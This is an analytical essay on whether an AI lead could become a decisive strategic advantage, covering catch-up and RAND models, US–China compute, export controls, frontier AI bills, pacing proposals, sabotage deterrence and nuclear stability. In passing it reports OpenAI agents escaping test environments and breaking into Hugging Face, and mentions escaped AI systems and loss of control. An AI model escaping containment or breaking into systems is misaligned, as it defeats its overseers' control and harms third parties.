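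Copying slows down as a follower gets closer to the leader, because there is less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that does some research of its own and also copies a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Suppose the gap is 40 units, the follower's own research adds one unit a month, and it copies 10 percent of the gap a month. If the leader stopped, the follower would need about 16 months to come close to drawing level, compared with the eight months it would take to close the gap at its starting pace of five units a month.

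That figure follows from the paper's formula, in which catching up takes ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months. Here *a* is the follower's own research speed, *δ* is the share it copies, and *G* is the gap at the start. In the example, this is ln(5) / 0.1, or 16.1 months.

For a more realistic case, the paper uses figures from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, which give the leader a lead of four to eight months and the follower about a year to catch up if the leader halts. It infers that copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap a month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Both percentages are the values that make the model fit its other assumptions, and nobody has measured them directly.

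The example with 40 units also shows that a lead can last without growing. If the leader keeps moving at five units a month, the follower matches its speed and the gap stays at 40. If research and copying both become twice as fast in both countries, the gap stays at 40 units and the follower's delay falls from eight months to four. If research becomes twice as fast in both countries but copying doesn't speed up at all, the gap grows to 80 units and the delay stays at eight months.

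Kokotajlo and Davidson have argued about whether an early lead is more likely to grow or fade. Kokotajlo thinks copying would stay close to human speed because engineers would still have to buy a new product, take it apart and adapt their factories. By then the leader might have replaced it with something better. Foreign spies would also have fewer people to bribe once AI systems did all the secret research. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI systems too, and that these should speed up copying at least as much as invention.

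Whether an early lead lasts depends mostly on how good the followers' AI is. Davidson accepted that, in an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, systems six months behind might be too weak to copy the leader's products in time. But he expected software progress to eventually hit limits, and the followers' AI to then become about as good as the leader's. Followers could still catch up if building up industry took many more years. Kokotajlo thought that by then the leader would be too far ahead in factories and robots, and would probably have found a way to slow its rivals.

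So a software lead could be overwhelming for a year and then fade, unless the leader used that year to build something that lasted longer. Chips and power stations are good candidates because followers can't copy them as quickly as they can copy an idea. This gives the buyers' supporters a better argument than the size of anyone's software lead, although the leader would still have to decide to use its time this way.

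### RAND's simulations

The economist Tobias Sytsma built RAND's model to find out when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. He calls a lasting lead a "decisive economic advantage", a term that covers only economic strength. Whether the leader could dominate others by force would still depend on deterrence and politics.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, *x*, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, *h*, is how much more equipment for running AI the leader has. These three gaps and a gap in ordinary capital together produce an income gap, *y*. All the gaps are natural logarithms, so 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

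After the head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in *x* = *ax* + *βz*
- change in *z* = *bz* + *ρx* − *τ*(*z* − *h*)
- change in *h* = *ch* + *μy*

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* describe how each gap would change by itself. If *a* is −0.14, the technology gap halves every five years as the follower catches up. If *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, and the gap widens. The other terms describe how one gap affects another. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (*β*), better AI spreads more widely (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*).

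The term with *τ* applies only when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run. In that case, the term slows the spread of AI, and *h* replaces *z* in the first line because nobody can learn from systems that aren't running.

A lead can grow even if *a* and *b* are both negative. When hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps shrink only if *a* + *b* is negative and *ab* is greater than *βρ*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about 18 percent a year on its own. But *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, which makes *βρ* 0.81 and *ab* 0.04, so the lead grows. In another example, *a* and *b* are both −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. That makes *ab* 0.0625 and *βρ* 0.005, so the lead fades.

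A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but the follower may still fall further behind. If the leader spends its extra income on hardware, it can run more AI, learn more from using it and earn more money to buy more hardware. Sytsma compares the hardware to a moat that widens as the leader gets richer.

He ran the model 4,000 times, choosing most of the numbers at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widened all three gaps. The largest advantages, lasting 24 months, could put the leader about seven times ahead in technology. Investment moved to wherever it was most productive, quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest. The table shows how often the lead faded and how often the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

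| Head start | Lead faded, fast investment | Lead faded, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

The lead faded in about 20 percent of runs, however long the head start was, so a longer head start made the extreme gap more likely but did not make the lead more likely to last. This is because, in the equations, the head start sets only the initial size of the gap, and whether the gap grows depends on the same numbers whatever its size.

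In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold. On average, the leader was only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years, a much smaller gap than the phrase "decisive economic advantage" suggests. Many countries have neighbours that are richer by more than that.

For a hundredfold gap to open, the leader's income had to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades. RAND counts every run with a positive *a* as containing an intelligence explosion, and 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps occurred in those runs. These gaps took a median of about 10 years to open, and some took only three. Only 82 runs reached a hundredfold gap without an explosion, nearly all of them through hardware, and they took a median of about 14.5 years.

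The results depend heavily on the range for *a*, which runs from −0.3 to 0.5. Every value in that range was equally likely, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive *a*. When *a* is positive, the ranges for the other parameters ensure that the lead grows. About 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500. If only a quarter of the runs had used a positive *a* and these rates had stayed the same, about 24 percent of all runs would have reached a hundredfold gap instead of 51 percent. So the figures of 39 to 62 percent aren't estimates of how likely economic dominance is.

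Sytsma acknowledges how uncertain the ranges are. To get the upper limit of 0.5, he started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap after followers had copied what they could. That last assumption largely presupposes an answer to the question Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about. He had no historical evidence for *β* and *ρ*, and used the full range from 0 to 1.

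The lower limit may understate the effect of copying. When *a* is −0.3, the technology gap shrinks by about 26 percent in a year. At the rate in *Agreements Have a Clock*, copying alone would close about 72 percent of a gap in a year if the leader stood still. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because RAND's 26 percent covers technology across a whole economy and already subtracts whatever the leader gains from its own AI. Still, if copying were anywhere near as fast as the 72 percent figure implies, many more leads would fade.

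The model also assumes that a larger gap does not make catching up proportionally easier. Sytsma notes that if followers copied more intensively as they fell further behind, a lead that grows without limit in his model would settle at a very large but finite size. The follower would still be far poorer, but it might be able to afford a nuclear deterrent.

A bigger problem for the buyers' supporters is that the model can't be used to predict who will lead. In the model, one economy leads at the start and has every initial advantage. The model also leaves out chance, so no discovery or failed project can put the follower in front. Anyone who argues that today's leader will win has to get that assumption from outside the model.

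*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies and finds that the lead can shift from one to the other. As long as AI mostly helps people do their work, the United States keeps a stable lead because of its computing infrastructure and more mature technology. When AI systems work independently, output depends more on their number and capability, and China can narrow the gap and in some conditions overtake the United States. This result relies on assumptions about how fast China's AI systems will multiply and improve, so it isn't a better forecast than RAND's. But it shows that an advantage at one stage of AI development may matter much less at the next.

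### Acting at a fivefold gap

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still escape after falling well behind. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, restarted them from the point where the leader was five times richer, and let the follower try one of two policies for the rest of the 20 years. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's advanced chips and supply chains to slow its research and hardware growth. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. He tried weak, medium and strong versions of each.

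| Policy | Strength | Averted the hundredfold gap, with an intelligence explosion | Averted it, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial worked well against leads that grew through hardware and income, because it weakened several of the links they depended on. It did little against an intelligence explosion. In the intelligence explosion runs where strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average.

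But the policies Sytsma chose only mildly restrain the explosion itself. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06, and *a* can be as high as 0.5. At 0.5, the technology gap would double by itself about every 1.4 years, and strong denial would lengthen that to about 1.6 years. The test shows, unsurprisingly, that small restrictions can't stop a fast explosion. A policy that deprived the leader of most of its new chips might do much more, but the test didn't cover restrictions that large.

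It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would impose full-stack denial. Restricting another country's chip supply requires control of something that country needs and can't make itself. The United States can restrict China's supply because it and its allies dominate parts of chip production. A follower without such control would have to find allies that had it or use sabotage.

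The runs with an intelligence explosion best support RAND's view that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. In those runs, strong denial averted the hundredfold gap about 25 percent of the time if it began early, roughly twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. Without an explosion, the start date made little difference to strong denial as long as it came fairly early. The strength of the policy mattered a great deal, since strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial when both began at a fivefold gap.

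Acting early helps partly because the leader still has further to go. A twofold lead in wealth has to grow fiftyfold to reach a hundredfold, while a fivefold lead has to grow only twentyfold. A policy that slows the leader by the same amount in both cases is therefore more likely to keep the lead below a hundredfold until year 20 if it starts when the lead is twofold. This holds for almost any self-reinforcing lead, so it doesn't depend on Sytsma's more speculative numbers.

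The simulations therefore give a follower a good reason not to wait for proof that it is losing permanently, but they don't show that the purchases of the 2020s determine the outcome. In the runs without an explosion, a follower that was already five times poorer could usually still escape with a strong enough policy. If the lead was going to fade anyway, early action would sacrifice trade and antagonise the leader for no benefit. When the gap is small, a follower may find it very hard to tell whether the lead will fade or grow into dominance.

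## What compute, laboratory leads and policy already fix in 2026

At the end of 2026, the United States is far ahead of China in computing power but only months ahead in the quality of its AI models. The leading American laboratories are so closely matched that nobody can be confident which will be ahead in a year. Early conditions are therefore more likely to settle which country gets a decisive strategic advantage than which company does, if they settle either.

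### Countries

The research group Epoch AI estimates on its page *Geopolitics of AI* that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow.

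Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in the country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that it can do as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware. That is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images of Horinger's cooling equipment to work out how much power its computers could draw, then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with chips it had sold about four months earlier.

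The estimate for Horinger is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, when another building should open. But Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, Horinger would by then have only about 3 percent of the largest site's capacity.

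China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. China does have plenty of electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how its new power stations could help it narrow the gap in AI. That power is of limited use without chips, but it would let China move quickly if it got them.

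The gap in models is much smaller. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with about seven times the compute. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China and a group of rich democracies as level in AI models, though they consider the democracies dominant in chips and cloud computing. The best Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Most of the world therefore has access to AI only months behind the best American products.

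Copying explains part of this, but American compute is also split among many companies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of researchers and experiments doesn't double the speed of progress. That is about the square root of 3.5, and by the same rule even a ninefold advantage would make research only three times as fast. China might also pool its laboratories' chips, which would be harder for American companies that compete with one another.

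Parrack still thinks compute matters more than the lead in models, because a country with nine times the compute could run about nine times as many AI workers of the same quality. This is convincing if gaining the advantage would take a vast amount of routine work, such as designing and building thousands of interceptors. It is less convincing if the advantage depends on one discovery, such as a way to track every submarine, because a country with fewer AI workers could make that discovery first.

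The chips a country already has don't guarantee much either, because even a large lead would soon disappear if the country stopped buying. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held, today's AI compute would make up about 40 percent of the world total in a year, 16 percent in two years and 6 percent in three.

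So the buyers' supporters have a better case if they point to the ability to keep buying. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so American companies have far more money for the next round of chips. But they depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026). A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's new AI compute, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such a shock as the United States.

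If anyone gains the advantage in the next few years, the holder will probably be American. For China to gain it, something would have to go badly wrong for the United States, or China would need a discovery that depended little on compute. The compute figures make an American lead likely, but not American domination, because they don't show that either country could overcome the other's nuclear deterrent.

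### Laboratories

The contest between American companies is much closer. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

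The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's five-point lead equalled about four months of progress at that rate. That is roughly half of the American lead over China, or more, and it disappeared in little more than a week. Anyone who had used the scores on 10 November to predict which company would win would have had no reason to keep that prediction on the 18th.

The lead in data centre size has also changed hands. According to Epoch AI, sites owned by Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each been the world's largest at some point since August 2024. The owner of a site often isn't the company that uses it. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceX built, and Amazon built its record-holding site at New Carlisle for Anthropic. SpaceX owns the largest data centre, but it didn't make either of the models that tied for first place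 in November.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. This makes it hard for a newcomer to develop leading models without a deal with one of a few suppliers, and gives those suppliers some power over which companies can continue to do so. Google, which has its own leading models, could in principle keep its chips instead of renting them to a competitor.

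One laboratory could still grow quickly by taking compute that the others would otherwise get, because much of the world's AI compute is still outside the top laboratories. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to capture a much larger share within a few years. After that, they could expand only about as fast as the world makes chips, unless they took compute from each other.

Accidents can set a laboratory back by more than its lead. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Its rivals are close enough that another such setback could decide which company reaches the most powerful systems first, and nobody could predict that from chip ownership alone.

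Public scores may also not show which company is really ahead. OpenAI's cancelled release shows that a company can have a strong model that never gets a public score. *The Quantum Insider* reported in November 2026 that a start-up called Physical Superintelligence had used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The November tie was between released products, and one company may be well ahead of the others with models it hasn't released. If so, its lead could be important because its rivals and its government don't know about it. A laboratory could use such a model for months to improve the next one before releasing anything.

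The visible record includes quick reversals and expensive accidents, which suggests that the ranking of the laboratories is still open. However, a hidden lead of this kind could mean that the winner is already settled.

### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, memory and chipmaking equipment to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Epoch AI noted that, as of April 2026, American rules generally allowed them to rent computing power in other countries. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also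 helps Chinese models spread.

These leaks weaken the controls, but the controls still matter a great deal. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at about the same speed. The smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so three million H200s would more than double its stock.

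The export controls are a better candidate for an early decisive choice than the chip purchases. American companies would have bought most of their chips for profit under almost any government, but refusing to sell chips to China was a political decision that a different president might not have made. A later president could also reverse it, which weakens the view that early choices decide the outcome, and the H200 example suggests that one large reversal could undo years of restriction. The controls therefore make an American holder more likely but don't guarantee one.

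Congress could make the policy harder to reverse. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three export-control bills that Dario Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As first introduced, AI Overwatch would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to rival countries, and Chip Security would require exported chips to report their location. Such laws would mainly affect who could gain the advantage and would have little effect on what an American holder did with it.

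### Bills on frontier AI

Three other proposals in Congress would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. None was law as of 4 December 2026, when *Transformer* described them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards.
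- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Approval before release would protect the public from a dangerous product, but the advantage might come from a model that is never released. A company could use such a model to design its successor, or a government could use it for weapons research. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem because its evaluators would work inside the company. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, at least twice as long as the American lead over China. If progress is as fast as the officials' supporters expect,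 a company or government could gain the advantage before those measures take effect.

All three bills would also move some power from companies to the federal government. A regulator that can block a model can decide which laboratory falls behind, so the bills could change who gains the advantage within the United States even if they did nothing to help China. They would do much less to restrain the government. The regulator would be on the same side as a president who wanted to use a very powerful model against other countries, and the threat of a lawsuit from an injured third party would hardly matter to someone who could dominate the world.

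### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants to slow the process by which AI improves AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would, among other things, require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one.

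The proposal would delay superintelligence by much less than a year. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested it in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly worse than the one they were waiting for.

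But 126 days is a large part of the American lead over China. If American laboratories are six to nine months ahead and China doesn't slow down, a 60-day rule would use up about half to two-thirds of that lead, and the Americans would still reach superintelligence two to five months before China. This assumes the lead would otherwise stay the same in clock time. China might also slow down, since it would have less to copy, or it might speed up by stealing an American model during the wait. Parrack argues that slower progress would give American laboratories time to improve their security against theft.

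Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's closest rival drew level in about a week, so these self-imposed delays could lose Anthropic first place and change who gets the advantage. A rule that bound every American laboratory would mostly change when the advantage arrived.

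Critics object both to the length of the 14-day wait and to the company setting it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the pledge to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that superintelligence is six generations of models away, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but doesn't want the company that is winning it to decide how fast it should go. His objection applies less to a law than to a voluntary pledge, although a law that Anthropic helped to design might still suit Anthropic.

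Who gets to examine the model during the wait may matter more than how long the wait lasts. Amodei's plan would also give outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The evaluators might discover that a model has unusual abilities, or goals its developers never intended, before the company uses it to build anything stronger. That could give a legislature or the public a choice they would otherwise have missed, provided the evaluators were free to tell them.

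### What American control would leave open

"American" covers several very different holders. Anthropic's managers, a president with emergency powers or an AI system that had escaped from an American data centre would all count as American in Epoch AI's estimates. In both endings of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts with the same chips and lead, and the outcome depends on whether it goes back to a weaker model.

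Compute could affect such a decision indirectly, since a company with a comfortable lead can go back more easily, but the same lead also makes conquest easier. The American advantage in chips could give a cautious government time to make its AI safe and negotiate with its rivals, or give an ambitious one the means to disarm them. The 2026 figures give little reason to expect one kind of government over the other. The laws about evaluators are the most relevant to the question, because they would at least affect who knew what the holder's AI systems would do.

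## Whether rivals would act or bargain before the advantage arrives

Epoch AI can estimate the power of a Chinese data centre from satellite pictures, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. A country building towards a decisive strategic advantage should therefore expect its rivals to notice. Rivals who thought they were about to lose everything might sabotage the leader, attack it or demand a deal, so the period before the advantage arrives could matter more than its arrival.

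### The follower's choice

Suppose a follower values today's balance of power at 100, domination by the leader at 0 and a nuclear war at −100. Let *p* be the chance that the leader will dominate it if it does nothing. It has four options, and all the numbers are invented:

- Waiting is worth 100 × (1 − *p*).
- Sabotage, by hacking or bribing insiders, has a 60 percent chance of preserving the balance, a 10 percent chance of starting a war and a 30 percent chance of changing nothing. It is worth 80 − 30 × *p*.
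- A missile attack on the leader's data centres has a 60 percent chance of preserving the balance and a 40 percent chance of starting a war. It is worth 20.
- A deal preserves the balance unless the leader cheats and dominates the follower anyway, which has a 25 percent chance. It is worth 75.

| Chance of domination (*p*) | Wait | Sabotage | Attack | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 77 | 20 | 75 |
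| 30% | 70 | 71 | 20 | 75 |
| 50% | 50 | 65 | 20 | 75 |
| 90% | 10 | 53 | 20 | 75 |

As the arrival gets closer, waiting loses value much faster than sabotage does, and sabotage becomes the better choice once *p* passes about 29 percent. A deal soon beats both, but the leader has to agree to it. The missile attack looks terrible until *p* passes 80 percent, and even then it appeals only to a follower that can neither sabotage nor bargain. A follower might end up in that position. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

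But the follower can't observe *p*. Suppose the leader's new data centre is either training AI systems to design their own successors, which makes *p* 90 percent, or serving ordinary customers, which makes it 10 percent, and the two look the same from outside. If the follower puts the chance of successor training at one in five, its average estimate of *p* is 26 percent, so it waits, even if the training is real. At three in ten, the average is 34 percent, and the follower sabotages a building that is probably harmless. A small change in its intelligence agency's estimate can therefore decide whether the follower risks ignoring a dangerous project or sabotaging a harmless one.

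### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI, and they think states that understand this will hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil its training runs, so that the finished model performed poorly. If that didn't work, the saboteurs could openly attack cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the AI powers are already vulnerable to this kind of sabotage, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage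 the site in the meantime.

The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The case shows that leaders find preventive action tempting but may not take it.

One objection is that nobody knows what should trigger the sabotage. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would consider unacceptable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that fully autonomous AI research can serve as the trigger. They add that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American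 power grid.

The comparison with the grid is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but laboratories may cross the line into autonomous research gradually, with people checking a little less of the work each month. By Amodei's account, companies had already moved some way toward autonomous research by September 2026, and no rival had announced that any of them had gone too far.

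Detection is a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors and surprised senior officials in Washington. Spies who count chips can miss a better algorithm. Fear of missing one could also start a spiral in which each side strikes early because it expects the other to.

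Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that inspections would help. This is fair, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work, since rivals can't sabotage a project they don't know about. Rivals would also need time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think they would have it, because autonomous research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take only days or weeks.

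The threat may also be too dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If the chance of sabotage starting a war were 30 percent instead of 10, and the chance of it changing nothing were 10 percent, the follower in the table would wait until *p* reached 67 percent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

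Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND object that a leader loses its project if it stops, and loses much the same thing if it carries on until somebody sabotages it. If sabotage works 60 percent of the time, carrying on leaves a 40 percent chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leader would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They hope only that sabotage would delay a dangerous bid for the advantage for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

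### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the follower

The follower's fear of waiting depends on how bad losing the race would be. If its nuclear weapons would still deter the winner, losing might be humiliating and damaging without threatening its survival.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that rivals would probably act or bargain before the advantage arrives. A state can deter a stronger enemy from invading if it can destroy a few of that enemy's cities, which is why even North Korea is fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can outbid a stronger opponent.

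To get around this, an attacker would need a disarming strike, which would rely on thousands of machines that nobody could test together. If the target has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent for each weapon, the chance rises to 82 percent, so a very capable AI might make the strike likely to succeed. But the attacker would have to trust a 99.9 percent estimate that it had never checked in practice.

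Fearon suggests the defender could also respond by using decoys, isolating command systems more strictly from computer networks, and hiding nuclear devices on the seabed or smuggling them into the attacker's country. He thinks a country without advanced AI could do much of this. A cyberattack on command systems would probably wear off, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

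His argument is strongest if the defender has time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. An attacker whose AI designed new sensors in a year could get well ahead of that schedule. Decoys and smuggled bombs would be quicker, but they would bring their own dangers, such as a hidden device falling into the wrong hands.

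Rendall and colleagues are less willing to predict. They suggest that people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers this kind of argument by saying that if AI can do anything at all, discussing policy is pointless. Both are right, but policy needs some basis, and the practical difficulties Fearon lists are real.

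If the follower valued losing the race at 60 instead of 0, because it would keep a working deterrent, it would wait until *p* reached about 71 percent before turning to sabotage. A secure nuclear force therefore makes an attack on AI projects less likely, but only if the follower believes the force is secure. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

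### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and conclude that the Chinese government would see the American project as a threat to its survival, and might risk a limited attack to stop it.

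They think the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

- China might not understand what was happening, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning, which would mean a close race that the United States could lose.

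China keeps up if its spies can steal the American research, but security good enough to stop them gives China more reason to attack.

Even a country that won the race without a war could lose control of its AI, because a lead large enough to overwhelm every other country probably requires very fast progress, which is when loss of control is most likely. And whoever did control the AI would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, which they could use to end its democracy even if the country had raced to protect it.

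Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to. In their example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected payoff whenever a state thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give each state enough confidence to hold back.

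The argument depends mostly on the figure of 2. A government that trusted its engineers and expected no attack might put the value of winning alone at 12, and it would then race regardless of what its rival did. The argument is therefore strongest against people who say that a race is both winnable and necessary, and weaker against those who think the dangers are small.

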